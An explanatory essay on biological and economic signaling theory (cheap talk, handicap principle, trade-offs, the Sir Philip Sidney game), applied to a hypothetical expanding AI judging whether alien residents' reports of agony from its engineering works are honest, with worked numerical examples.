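# Honest Signaling Theory and the Trustworthiness of Alien Reports of Suffering

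## Why might an alien's report of suffering be false?

Signaling theory explains when a listener can believe a message even though the sender would gain by lying. Biologists apply it to begging nestlings and roaring stags, and economists apply it to job applicants, who know more about their own abilities than employers do. The problem is especially hard for reports of suffering because nobody can directly observe whether another being suffers.

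Suppose an expanding AI, an artificial agent that spreads through space and uses the resources it finds, has begun engineering works on an inhabited world. The works shake the ground for a long way around. The residents, whose language the AI has learned to understand, report that the vibration causes them agony, and they ask it to stop. The AI would lose time, energy and perhaps the site by stopping. If the report is true, carrying on would torment a whole population for as long as the works last. But residents who felt nothing from the vibration might still want their planet left alone, and might claim agony because that seemed the best way to achieve it.

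No one has found confirmed evidence of aliens (*After nearly 70 years of searching, humanity has found no confirmed evidence*, Space Daily, 2026), so every application of signaling theory to them is an inference from animals and people on Earth. Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argue that the theory also applies to life that evolved elsewhere, though they limit this claim to naturally evolved minds.

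### Signals and cues

The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as "any act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms", provided that it evolved because of that effect and works because the receiver's response also evolved. This definition is widely used, and Stegmann (2013) gives it in full in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*. The sender gives the signal, and the receiver reacts to it.

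The second condition fails in the alien case because the AI and the residents have no shared evolutionary history, and the AI's response to their words comes from its design and learning. The residents also choose their words for the occasion. The definition therefore needs to be slightly wider, so that a signal is an act or structure that evolved, or that a sender chose, to change a receiver's behaviour.

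A cue is something a receiver can learn from even though the sender did not produce it to influence that receiver. Stegmann's example is the rattlesnake's rattle, which is a signal because it probably evolved to ward off predators. But a warmer snake also clicks faster, and the pitch of the rattle varies with the snake's size. When researchers played recorded rattles to California ground squirrels, the squirrels flagged their tails more at the sound of a warm snake, which is more agile and so more dangerous, than at the sound of a cold one. The snake gains nothing by revealing its temperature to squirrels, so the rattle is a cue to temperature as well as a signal of venom.

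On the inhabited world, the statement "we are in agony" is a signal. If the AI notices that the residents have abandoned every dwelling near the works, that is a cue. The cue is in some ways better evidence, because the residents didn't leave for the AI to see. This advantage may not last, because once the residents learn that the AI counts empty dwellings, they can empty some on purpose.

### What counts as honest

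In signaling theory, unlike in ordinary speech, honesty doesn't depend on intention. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, call a signal reliable when some feature of it correlates consistently with an attribute of the sender or its surroundings, and receivers benefit from knowing about that attribute. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, define an honest signal in nearly the same way and state that it requires no intention on the sender's part. Dishonesty doesn't require intention either. If a species' distress calls had grown louder over the generations because louder calls brought more help, they could mislead a listener without any individual meaning to.

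An honest signal need not correlate perfectly with what it indicates. Searcy and Nowicki count a signal as "honest on average" if a receiver does better by attending to it than by ignoring it. In their example, larger male frogs have deeper croaks, so a female can learn something about a male's size from the pitch, although the correlation is often rather low.

They also raise a difficulty that applies to aliens. A signal is reliable only about a particular attribute, and an observer has to know which attribute the receiver cares about. If the females were looking for older males, a croak that tracked size perfectly might still be a poor guide for them. Likewise, a resident's cry might track the strength of the vibration precisely, and so be an honest signal of vibration, without being an honest signal of agony, which is what the AI is trying to detect.

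### Conflict of interest

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that natural selection favours behaviour that helps the actor, so an animal signals to get the receiver to do something that benefits the sender. They rejected the earlier tendency to treat animal communication as cooperation, in which both sides gain from clear and informative signals. They held that any information conveyed is as likely as not to be false, and suggested that biologists might do better to give up the concept of information altogether.

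Krebs and Dawkins's original claim, that signals manipulate receivers rather than inform them, went too far. Searcy and Nowicki set out the main objection. If signals held nothing of use to receivers, receivers would evolve to ignore them, senders would gain nothing by sending them, and signaling would disappear. Krebs and Dawkins revised their view in 1984. Billings and Blumstein (2019) describe the revised view as one in which the sender tries to manipulate the receiver, the receiver tries to read the sender's mind, and selection acts on both. Számadó and colleagues still endorse a weaker version of the original claim, that signals provide information but have the function of influencing receivers. On this view, the residents' report is an attempt to get the works stopped, whether or not they are in agony.

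Researchers disagree about how far receivers' judgment can keep signals honest. Számadó and colleagues argue that signals can persist without being honest even on average, and they cite edible butterflies that copy the wing patterns of toxic ones. The example is not conclusive, because a bird may still benefit from avoiding the pattern if toxic butterflies are common enough. Either way, if a species has an old and elaborate way of expressing distress, that would be weak evidence that a given expression is true.

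A sender is under pressure to mislead when there is a conflict of interest, meaning that it would sometimes gain if the receiver believed something false. Searcy and Nowicki describe how such a conflict can ruin a signal. Suppose that animals in a contest reliably show how willing they are to fight, and the less willing one backs down. A cheat that always shows the highest willingness will win contests without fighting, so cheats multiply until the display is useless to receivers, which evolve to ignore it. When interests coincide, there is no such pressure. According to Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Krebs and Dawkins expected conflict to produce an arms race between manipulative senders and sceptical receivers, with signals that take more and more effort to produce. They expected common interests to produce signals that take little effort, which they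 called "conspiratorial whispers".

A conflict does no harm if the receiver can check the report. *Depression and suicidality as evolved credible signals of need in social conflicts* (Gaffney, Adams and colleagues, 2022) adds a second condition, private information. If two bargaining parties each know what the other stands to gain or lose, neither can bluff much. If only the sender knows how badly off it is, it has a reason to exaggerate, and the receiver has a reason to discount what it hears. The residents have both a conflict with the AI and private information about their own states. Their words alone are cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. The biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, a famous proposal, is that signals are honest because they are costly.

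Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the conflict does to the value of a report. Stegmann works through the case of a red deer stag that hears a rival roar. Before the roar, he gives even odds that the rival is weak. Strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time and weak ones 5% of the time. If the rival roars frequently, the probability that he is weak falls to

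(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06.

Suppose the AI has the same starting point, with purely illustrative numbers. The odds are even that the vibration causes agony, and there is an 80% chance that residents in agony would say so. If residents who felt no agony would claim it only 5% of the time, the report raises the probability of agony to 94%. If the prize were tempting enough that they would claim it 40% of the time, the report raises the probability to only 67%. If they would claim it 80% of the time, the probability stays at 50%. The residents may be in agony in all three cases, but their report is weaker evidence of it when they would be more likely to make the claim falsely.

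### Damage, need, preference and suffering

"Agony" is also an ambiguous word to put in an alien's mouth. At least five different things could lie behind it.

Nociception is the detection of damage, or of something that threatens damage, and does not by itself imply any feeling. Pain, as defined for humans, is an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience". The two are only loosely linked, since the nervous system can amplify or inhibit pain according to circumstances. Williams (2023), in *Pain*, notes that much research on mice measures how readily they pull a paw away from a stiff hair, and that critics regard this as a reflex that shows hypersensitivity and may not show pain. Even in mammals, which have been studied extensively, no biological marker separates the behaviours that go with pain from those that go with fear or sickness (Williams, 2023).

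Need is how much a sender would lose without help, whether or not it feels anything. A seedling, for example, needs water. Preference is a tendency to choose one outcome over another. Residents could prefer a still planet to a shaking one for religious or aesthetic reasons. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and suffering is an experience that feels bad.

Need and suffering can occur separately. Residents with no sentience could lose their harvest to the vibration and have a real and serious need without suffering. Sentient residents could suffer terribly from a hum that damages no tissue. A report can therefore be accurate about one of these states and false about the other. Residents who say "agony" when they mean that their crops are failing are describing a real loss by the wrong name. The mistake matters because the AI might reasonably offer compensation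 for a lost harvest, but would have a much stronger reason to stop at once if the residents were in agony.

### Four ways a report can mislead

The residents might invent their agony, reporting it when they feel none. This fits Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception, under which a receiver registers something from a sender and responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if what the signal usually means were true, but it isn't. The textbook example is an alarm call given when no predator is near.

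The residents may exaggerate, reporting an unpleasant vibration as unbearable. Distress comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between exaggeration and invention. A resident who finds the vibration faintly annoying and reports agony has made up nearly all of that agony. Exaggeration is probably harder for the AI to deal with than invention, because an investigation that finds some real distress will seem to confirm the whole report.

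Residents in agony may conceal it by saying nothing or by understating it. Visible weakness can be dangerous: Williams describes an experiment in which fish preferentially attacked injured squid. Mice in pain show it more in front of a littermate than in front of a stranger, and people often suppress pain in front of strangers too. The residents may likewise hide their pain from an expanding AI that has arrived uninvited and begun to dig, since it is a stranger to them.

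Biologists disagree about whether silence counts as deception. Some say it does when an animal benefits by withholding a signal it would typically give. Searcy and Nowicki doubt this. They describe an animal that calls when it finds more food than it can eat but keeps quiet about smaller finds. Its call is still reliable, and it has broken no convention. Whether or not silence counts as deception, the AI can treat it as evidence of well-being only if the residents would normally have complained.

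The residents may sincerely express what they feel, and the AI may misread it. It might mistake a ritual greeting for a scream, or mistake agony for calm because residents in agony go still. Humans make similar mistakes with one another. Williams describes patients who show more pain when a clinician is present, which observers often take for wilful exaggeration. She suggests instead that people hold pain back in front of strangers and show it among presumed allies. People with chronic pain commonly report that others do not believe them. The facial expression typical of acute pain tends to appear in chronic pain only during flare-ups, so a calm face is weak evidence that someone is not in pain. An alien would have none of the facial muscles that humans use to express pain, many of which even mice share, so misreading would presumably be most common early in contact.

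A sender can also be sincere but wrong. Searcy and Nowicki call a false signal, such as an alarm call at a shadow, an "error" if the sender doesn't benefit from it. A resident who blames the works for an ache that has another cause, and gains nothing by it, has made such an error.

Only invention, exaggeration and concealment are strategic, so removing the incentive to lie would reduce them but not misreading. An AI that treated every false impression as a lie would look for a motive when it needed a better translation.

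### True reports made for advantage

People are at least as likely to make the opposite mistake and treat every strategic report as false. Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception requires both that the sender benefit and that the message be false, and a report can meet the first condition without the second. Someone with a broken leg may wait until other people are within earshot and then shout as loudly as possible to get their help, but the report of injury is still true.

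Residents in agony would behave in much the same way. They would choose their most persuasive speakers, time the appeal for when the AI could still change its plans, and perhaps leave out their other reasons for disliking the works. Evidence of planning would show only what the AI already knew, that the residents want something from it.

The AI would need to know whether residents who were not in agony would have planned in the same way. A motive counts against a report only to the extent that it makes the report more likely when the report is false, and here both groups have a motive. Residents in agony have more to gain from a halt to the works than those who merely dislike the noise. If the AI disbelieved anyone who stood to benefit, it would disbelieve every resident in agony.

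## Does a signal have to be costly to be honest?

A signal can be honest even if it costs the honest sender little or nothing. The AI might still ignore the residents when they say they are in agony, since saying so costs them nothing, and wait for a sacrifice. Many biologists would have approved, because for decades the leading view in their field was that a signal had to be costly to be honest. The mathematical models behind that view support only the narrower claim that a signal stays honest when faking it would cost a sender more than the sender would gain.

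### What free messages can convey

Cheap talk gives a receiver no information when every sender wants the same response. If the residents all wanted the works stopped regardless of what they felt, they would all say "agony", and their words would be as uninformative as a threat display that every animal gives at full strength. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which senders in different states send the same signal. In a separating equilibrium, their signals differ, so a receiver can tell them apart.

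A sender can convey some information to a receiver when their interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action affects them both. Unless their interests coincide, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the ranges can be finer when their interests are closer.

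Suppose the works also supply the residents with electricity, so they want less vibration but don't want the works to stop. Their distress is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100. The AI wants to cut the vibration by a percentage equal to their distress. The residents want a cut 10 points deeper, and both sides dislike a cut that is larger or smaller than the one they want. If the AI took exact figures at face value, residents at 40 would report 50. If it learned to subtract 10, they would report 60, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

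A cruder language is stable. Residents whose distress is below 30 say "mild", and the rest say "severe". The AI cuts the vibration by 15%, the middle of the range from 0 to 30, when it hears "mild", and by 65% when it hears "severe". Residents at 20 want a 30% cut, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so they have no reason to exaggerate. Residents at 50 want 60% and say "severe". Residents at exactly 30 want 40%, which is 25 points from either cut, so they don't mind which word they use.

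If the residents wanted only 5 points more than the AI did, three different words could still be informative. If they wanted 25 points more, the AI could learn nothing from a free message. Communication also depends on the AI listening. If it ignores the residents, they have no reason to choose their words carefully, and then it has no reason to start listening.

### Paying to be believed

Where interests conflict more sharply, something other than common interest has to deter lying. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that cost can do this if it differs between senders. The lecture notes *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model* give a numerical example. Able workers produce 2 and other workers produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Schooling doesn't raise anyone's output, but a length of schooling *y* costs an able worker *y*/2 and any other worker *y*.

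Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. That much schooling costs an able worker 0.75, which leaves 1.25. This is more than 1, so able workers go to school. It would cost a less able worker 1.5, which would leave only 0.5, so less able workers don't go. Employers then pay everyone the right wage, even though the schools have taught nobody anything useful.

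Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers equally well, and a higher one only costs the able workers more. Able workers may even be better off without signaling. If half of all workers were able and nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average of 1.5, which is more than the 1.25 that able workers keep here.

Zahavi reached a similar idea in 1975 by thinking about peacocks. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces its history. Zahavi wanted to know why a female should trust a male's display, since a feeble male would also like to look vigorous. He answered that a long train makes survival harder, so a male that has survived to breed despite having one has passed a test. He later said that the waste itself makes a display reliable, and he extended the principle to all communication, including signals between the cells of one body.

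Early mathematical models of the test did not support it, partly because a choosy female's offspring would inherit the burden as well as the father's quality. Richard Dawkins pointed out that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. In 1977 Zahavi also proposed that males adjust their displays to their condition, and that a display of a given size is a greater burden for a male in poor condition than for one in good condition. The second claim is essentially Spence's condition applied to animal displays.

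Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, put the idea into mathematics. Each male has a quality that females can't see. He chooses how much to advertise, and females infer his quality from his advertising. Advertising lowers his fitness, and being judged better raises it. The fitness a male loses by advertising slightly more, relative to what he gains by being judged slightly better, is smaller for better males. Under these conditions there is a stable outcome in which better males advertise more and females infer every male's quality correctly.

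In Grafen's example, a male of quality *q* who advertises at level *a* survives with probability *q* raised to the power *a*. If he survives, his number of mates is proportional to *p* cubed, where *p* is the quality females infer from his advertising. If the worst males have a quality of 0.2 and advertise at the minimum level of 1, a male of quality 0.4 does best to advertise at about 2.7, and a male of quality 0.8 at about 6.9.

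Suppose the weaker male copies the stronger one's display. Females take him for a 0.8, so he can expect eight times as many mates if he lives. But his chance of living falls from 8.5% to less than 0.2%, so he can expect far fewer mates overall. The stronger male survives the same display 21% of the time.

The size of an honest display also depends on the competition. If the worst males had a quality of 0.1, the male of quality 0.8 would have to advertise at 8.0 to show his quality. An AI that had learned to read displays of distress in one settlement could therefore misread them in another where the residents' condition varied more widely.

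Grafen concluded that Zahavi was right and that in persuasive signaling "only costs enforce honesty". He restricted the claim to cases where the sender would gain from being overrated. Worker bees whose queen has mated only once have no such conflict of interest, and he expected signals between them to be low-cost.

### The case against the handicap principle

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misread his own model. Copying the display would cut the weaker male's survival by a factor of about fifty for an eightfold gain in mates, so he doesn't copy it. The survival that the stronger male gives up is a by-product of his best strategy and does not deter the weaker one. They say that, in general, the cost honest senders actually incur is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

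Two changes to the schooling example show both halves of this claim. Suppose able workers enjoy school so much that it costs them nothing, while it costs the others as much as before. Able workers still attend and the others still stay away, so employers learn just as much, even though the signal is now free to everyone who sends it. Now suppose that 1.5 units of schooling cost every worker 0.2. Everyone attends, so employers learn nothing from attendance, although it is costly.

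Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the point more generally. They write the sender's fitness as *B* + *T*, where *B* is the benefit from the receiver's response and *T* is everything else that changes with the signal. A signaling system is honest and stable if each sender's fitness peaks at the signal that matches its true state. This condition fixes the slope of *T* at that signal and limits its curvature, but *T* can have any value there, because raising or lowering the whole fitness curve doesn't move its peak. An honest signal can therefore cost its sender something or nothing, or even benefit the sender regardless of the receiver's response. They found the same for models like Grafen's, in which survival and mating success multiply.

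### Costs and trade-offs

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó and colleagues propose to explain honesty in terms of trade-offs instead of costs. A cost is a single quantity, the amount a sender loses. A signaling trade-off is a relation between two quantities, possibly both benefits, where a sender can't get more of one without losing some of the other. When senders in different states face different trade-offs, they do best with different signals, so a receiver can tell them apart.

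Suppose the residents can hold a silent, day-long vigil beside the works. Attending takes no effort and does no harm, but anyone who attends can't harvest that day. A resident who feels nothing would otherwise harvest 50 baskets, while one in agony, too unwell to work properly, would harvest 10. If the AI believes the residents who attend, it will suspend the works for a while, which any resident would value at 30 baskets. Only residents in agony therefore gain by attending.

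| Display | A resident in agony gives up | A resident not in agony gives up | Who attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigil, when agony reduces the harvest | 10 baskets | 50 baskets | Only residents in agony |
| Vigil, when agony does not affect the harvest | 10 baskets | 10 baskets | Everyone |
| The same vigil, with a self-inflicted wound as bad as losing 15 baskets | 25 baskets | 25 baskets | Everyone |

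The wound makes the display costlier without making it more informative. The vigil without the wound is informative only where agony changes what a resident gives up to attend. Even then, attendance doesn't prove agony, because a resident whose field had flooded would also have little to lose by attending.

Számadó and other colleagues had already tested the theory on people in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022). They paired players at random, made one of each pair the signaller, and secretly assigned the signaller high or low quality. The signaller could send a strong or a weak request for a resource, which the receiver could grant or refuse. Depending on the treatment, high-quality signallers paid to send the strong request, sent it free, or received a bonus for it. The researchers also varied whether the strong request cost low-quality signallers more than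 high-quality ones. Requests were honest whenever low-quality signallers faced the higher cost, even if high-quality signallers received a bonus. Without that difference, costly requests were not honest.

The experiment shows that people respond to payoffs roughly as the models assume. It can't show which payoffs wild animals face, and most field researchers have measured the costs of signals but not their benefits.

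The theory also explains deception. Edible butterflies can copy toxic ones if growing the pattern involves the same trade-off for both. An animal close to death may display more than its condition warrants, because it has little future to lose.

### What the two sides really disagree about

Defenders of costly signaling can reply that they already explained honesty by the cost of faking. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, accept that an honest signal can cost almost nothing if faking it would cost enough. In their model, a trait such as tail length has a best size for flying, which is larger for better males, and a male does worse the further he is from his own best size. A poor male with a good male's tail would be further from his best size than the good male is, so faking costs him more.

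The amount of exaggeration depends on how steeply the best size rises with quality. If it rises steeply, a poor male would lose a lot by faking, so good males barely need to exaggerate. If it rises gently, he would lose little, so good males have to exaggerate a lot to stand out. In the model's units, the tails of the best males exceed their best size by nearly half a unit when the slope is 2, and by nearly two units when it is 0.5.

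Much of the dispute is about words. Both sides now accept that an honest signal need not cost its sender much, and that senders in different states must face different consequences for the same signal. They disagree about whether to call what deters a liar a cost. Zachar, one of the theorists who want to abandon the handicap principle, says in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* that the real question is what faking would cost a person "in terms of what else they could have done". Economists have long called this an opportunity cost.

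Zahavi's claim that waste makes signals reliable is an empirical one, and the models don't support it. Számadó and colleagues add that decades of fieldwork have produced no unambiguous evidence for it, even from the peacock's train. They predict that dishonest signals will be as costly as honest ones. How often honest animals bear high costs for their signals is also an empirical question, and Biernaskie and colleagues expect some of them to do so.

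It is also unclear whether evolution tends to produce complete honesty. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a standard signaling game and found that evolution was unlikely to reach handicap signaling and far more likely to reach a "hybrid" outcome, in which undeserving senders sometimes use the signal and receivers sometimes refuse it.

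*Honest Signaling* (Hurd 2010) illustrates partial honesty with a city where 5% of the $20 bills are counterfeit and nobody can tell which. People would still accept the bills, but would treat each one as worth $19. An AI could treat reports of agony the same way, acting on each one while allowing for the share that are false. It would need to estimate that share, which is much harder for feelings than for banknotes.

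### Signals that nobody can fake

Some signals, which biologists call indices, may be honest because the sender's body can't produce a false one. Hurd explains that the link between a toad's croak and its body size comes from the physics of sound production. The croak therefore shows the toad's size even if the toad would gain by seeming larger, and it can be honest without being costly.

Számadó and colleagues doubt that constraints are a separate explanation. They say that nobody has properly tested the supposed constraints, and that it is hard to tell an animal that can't fake a signal from one that would lose by faking it. A constraint that exists today also needs an evolutionary explanation. If toads could gain by croaking more deeply than their size warrants, something must have stopped them from evolving a way to do it.

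Defenders of costly signaling largely agree on this question. One of their papers, *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* (2014), describes an index as a mechanism that achieves honesty, and the cost of dishonesty as the reason evolution favours that mechanism.

An index of agony would be a bodily change that residents can't produce unless they are in agony. It would be excellent evidence, but the AI could find one only if it already knew which residents were in agony, so that it could check that the change appears in them and in no others. An index of vibration damage, such as a particular kind of tissue injury, would be much easier to establish, but it wouldn't show whether a resident is in agony.

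### Punishing cheats

A signal can also cost nothing to produce and still be dangerous to misuse, because of how receivers respond. Grafen describes a model by the biologist Magnus Enquist in which two animals, each weak or strong, want the same resource. Each sends one of two free signals, which come to mean "strong" and "weak". If the signals match, the animals fight. If they differ, the weak animal flees and the strong one takes the resource. A weak animal that signals "strong" will scare off weak rivals, but a strong rival, which would otherwise have let it flee, will attack it. With the right payoffs, bluffing is worse on balance than honesty, so both signals stay honest.

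Hurd suggests this works because enemies share an interest in avoiding a fight that might injure them, even though each wants to win.

The best-known examples of such signals are threat displays. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* (Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues, 2017) tested one in the Princess of Burundi, a cichlid fish that lives in groups with a strict hierarchy. The fish has a black horizontal stripe on its face, which it can darken or pale quickly and at little physiological cost by moving pigment within its cells. In staged 20-minute contests between 20 matched pairs, winners ended with dark stripes and losers with pale ones.

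They then falsified the signal by artificially darkening the stripes of some fish and paling those of others, and gave a control group a sham treatment. They put each fish in front of a mirror, because cichlids react to their reflection as though it were a rival. Fish with darkened stripes attacked the mirror 2.6 times as much as controls did, and fish with paled stripes attacked it 1.5 times as much. Fish with darkened stripes also began attacking sooner than controls, while there was no clear difference in delay between fish with paled stripes and controls.

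Most importantly, paled stripes drew more aggression than normal ones, which they should not have done if dark stripes simply provoked the fish. Darkened stripes also drew more, so fear of dark stripes doesn't seem to explain the results either. The fish seem to have been reacting to the mismatch between the stripe and its owner's behaviour. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that fish punish cheats, including those that feign weakness.

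The mirror removed differences in size and condition between the rivals, but it also made each fish both the cheat and the punisher. No fish deceived another and suffered for it, so we can only infer from these attacks that fish in the wild are penalized for lying.

Punishment would help the AI only if it could detect lies. A fish can check a rival's stripe against the way the rival fights, but the AI has no similar way to check a report of agony. If it punished residents whose reports it merely doubted, residents in agony would learn to keep quiet.

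### Costly displays and free testimony

Suppose the residents stop arguing and burn their harvest in front of the works. This shows the AI that they want the works stopped so much that they will give up a harvest, but it doesn't show that they are in agony. Residents who feel no pain and only want their planet left alone might want the works stopped just as much, and then they would burn the harvest too.

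Dishonest signals in nature are often costly too. Some birds put themselves in danger by feigning a broken wing to lure a predator away from their young. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* presents a mathematical model in which both honest and dishonest signals evolved to exaggerated sizes, though the honest ones grew larger because they also served as weapons.

A sacrifice is even weaker evidence of suffering when the residents have little left to lose. If they expect the works to destroy their farms anyway, they lose almost nothing by burning this year's harvest. The AI might take this desperate act as proof of agony, but residents who weren't in agony would lose just as little by it.

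Costless testimony can be good evidence when the AI's question gives the residents no reason to lie. Suppose the AI could run its machines at either of two vibration frequencies, with the same speed and expense, and asks the residents which is worse. Residents in agony would gain by answering truthfully, and the AI would lose nothing by acting on the answer. The answer alone wouldn't prove that either frequency hurts. But if settlements that couldn't confer all named the same one, the AI would have good reason to think that the vibration affects them in some way.

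## What would an honest signal of need cost, and when is it worth paying?

When a signal costs every sender the same amount, it can show need only if the cost exceeds what the help would be worth to a sender who could manage without it. Needy senders have to bear this cost, so proving need can use up much of the help's benefit. If enough senders are needy, both sides can do better when the receiver helps everyone without asking for proof.

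### Why the needy can afford to ask

In Spence's model, the higher wage was worth the same to every worker, but schooling cost some of them more. A signal of need can work even if it costs every sender the same, because needy senders gain more from the response.

The self-inflicted wound in the vigil example gave the AI no information because every resident valued a halt to the works at 30 baskets. Suppose instead that the vibration has cracked some residents' wells, so that a halt is worth 60 baskets to them and 30 to everyone else. If a display cost every resident 40 baskets, only those with cracked wells would make it.

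The biologist Charles Godfray applied this reasoning to nestlings in 1991. In his model, a chick knows how hungry it is and its parent doesn't. A given amount of begging costs every chick the same, but an extra worm helps a starving chick more than a well-fed one. The chick wants more food than the parent wants to give, because the parent also has to provide for its other offspring. The model has a stable outcome in which chicks beg harder the hungrier they are, so the parent can work out exactly how needy a chick is. Many biologists took this to mean that begging must be costly, but Számadó and colleagues later showed that the same model also has honest outcomes in which begging costs the chick nothing.

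### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Also in 1991, John Maynard Smith published a simpler model. He named it after the Elizabethan soldier Sir Philip Sidney, who was wounded at Zutphen and is said to have given his water to another wounded man, saying "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine". Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, call the two men Philip and Robert and make them relatives. Philip has the water. Robert may be needy or healthy, and only he knows which. He can send a costly signal of need or stay silent, and Philip then decides whether to give him the water. Whoever drinks it is certain to survive.

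| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples below |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | What a needy sender loses if he gets no help | 0.8 |
| *b* | What a healthy sender loses if he gets no help | 0.3 |
| *c* | What the signal costs, whether or not help comes | To be found |
| *d* | What the donor loses by helping | 0.15 |
| *m* | The share of senders who are needy | Varies |
| *k* | How much each player values the other's survival, relative to his own | 0.4 |

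The losses are in chances of survival, so without water a needy Robert has a 20% chance of living and a healthy one has a 70% chance. Biologists call *k* relatedness, and its value is one half for full siblings. Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that the players needn't be relatives, as long as each has a stake in the other's survival, as in a mated pair.

Suppose Philip gives up the water only when Robert signals. A healthy Robert who lies gains *b*, because he is now certain to have water. He also pays *c* for the signal, and he loses *kd*, because Philip's chances fall by *d* and Robert cares about Philip. Lying doesn't pay if these losses are greater than the gain. A needy Robert faces the same losses but gains *a*, so he will signal if *a* is the larger amount. Both types of sender are therefore honest when

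*a* > *c* + *kd* > *b*.

Philip must also want to act on the signal. He should want to help a needy Robert but not a healthy one, which requires

*a* > *d*/*k* > *b*.

The minimum signal cost that keeps healthy senders quiet is *b* − *kd*, which is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.24 with the values in the table. Strictly, the cost must be slightly higher, since at exactly 0.24 a healthy Robert would have no preference between lying and staying quiet.

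The required signal cost falls to zero if *kd* is at least as large as *b*. For instance, if a healthy Robert stood to lose only 0.05 without the water, he would care more about the 0.06 he lost through Philip and wouldn't ask even if asking were free. Maynard Smith said in a recorded interview on Web of Stories that this result "fell out of the model" and that he hadn't thought of it before. *The limits to cost free signalling of need between relatives* concludes that free signals of need are likely to be stable only if the least needy stand to gain much less from help than the most needy do.

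### The same game with an alien

Residents of another world would have no stake in the AI's success. Bergstrom and Lachmann didn't consider a sender with no stake in the donor's success, so the version below extrapolates from their model and uses invented numbers.

Suppose a drought strikes the inhabited world. The AI could send water to any settlement by diverting it from the cooling system of its works. Some settlements have deep wells and would probably survive anyway, but the AI can't tell which ones. A settlement can show its need by burning some of its food stores in front of the works, which lowers its chance of survival by *c*. The AI loses 0.15 by sending water, on a scale where losing the whole site is a loss of 1. It also cares somewhat about the residents, and gives each settlement's survival a weight *w* of 0.4 on the same scale.

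Since the residents don't mind what the AI loses, the term *kd* disappears from their side of the calculation. They are honest if

*a* > *c* > *b*,

and the AI wants to help only the needy settlements if

*a* > *d*/*w* > *b*.

Here *d*/*w* is 0.375, between 0.3 and 0.8, so the second condition holds. The minimum cost of a believable signal rises from 0.24 to 0.3. The residents have to burn more food than a relative would because nothing else deters them from lying.

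These conditions hold only if the AI cares moderately. If *w* were above 0.5, the AI would want to send water even to settlements with deep wells, so it wouldn't need proof. If *w* were below about 0.19, it wouldn't help even a settlement it knew was needy, and no display of need would change that. An AI that demands sacrifices before it will help must therefore care enough to help needy settlements, but not enough to help those with little need.

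### When proof costs more than it is worth

Suppose the settlements signal honestly, with each needy one burning food worth 0.3. A needy settlement then gets water worth 0.8, so it gains 0.5 overall. Its chance of survival is 70%, no better than that of a settlement with deep wells and no water from the AI. The AI values the settlement's gain at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and gives up 0.15 to provide the water. Compared with never helping anyone, the AI gains 0.05 for each needy settlement, or an average of 0.05*m* over all settlements.

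The AI could instead send water to every settlement and ignore any burning. The average settlement would gain 0.3 + 0.5*m*, so the AI would gain

0.4 × (0.3 + 0.5*m*) − 0.15.

This is more than 0.05*m* whenever *m* is above 0.2. The residents always prefer it, because every settlement gets water and nobody burns food.

| Share of settlements in need | AI's gain, honest signaling | AI's gain, water for all | Average settlement's gain, honest signaling | Average settlement's gain, water for all |
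|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | −0.010 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.0125 | 0.020 | 0.125 | 0.425 |

The threshold is 20% because the AI weighs two kinds of waste. When a needy settlement burns food worth 0.3, the AI counts a loss of 0.12. When the AI sends water to a settlement that could have managed without it, it gives up 0.15 to provide a benefit it values at 0.12, a loss of 0.03. Four unnecessary deliveries therefore waste as much as one needy settlement burning its food. If there are fewer than four comfortable settlements for every needy one, meaning more than 20% are needy, the AI does better to send water to all of them.

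If fewer than 15% of settlements were needy, the AI would send no water if none of them signaled, so honest signaling is better for both sides. Between 15% and 20%, the AI prefers signaling, but the residents would rather it sent water to everyone without requiring a signal. Above 20%, both sides are better off without signaling.

The bonfires are wasteful, but the information they provide has value. If the AI could measure the wells itself at no cost, it would gain 0.17 for each needy settlement instead of 0.05, and it would never do better by sending water to everyone. The same would be true of a signal that cost needy settlements nothing but deterred the others, which trade-off theory allows. The argument against asking for proof therefore applies only to proof that is costly for honest senders.

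### Bergstrom and Lachmann's general result

Honest signaling can also leave relatives worse off. With the values in the first table, if more than about 24% of Roberts were needy, Philip and Robert would both do worse with honest signaling than if Philip always gave up the water. Bergstrom and Lachmann showed that such cases exist in Maynard Smith's original game, and that they are typical in a version by Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen where need varies continuously.

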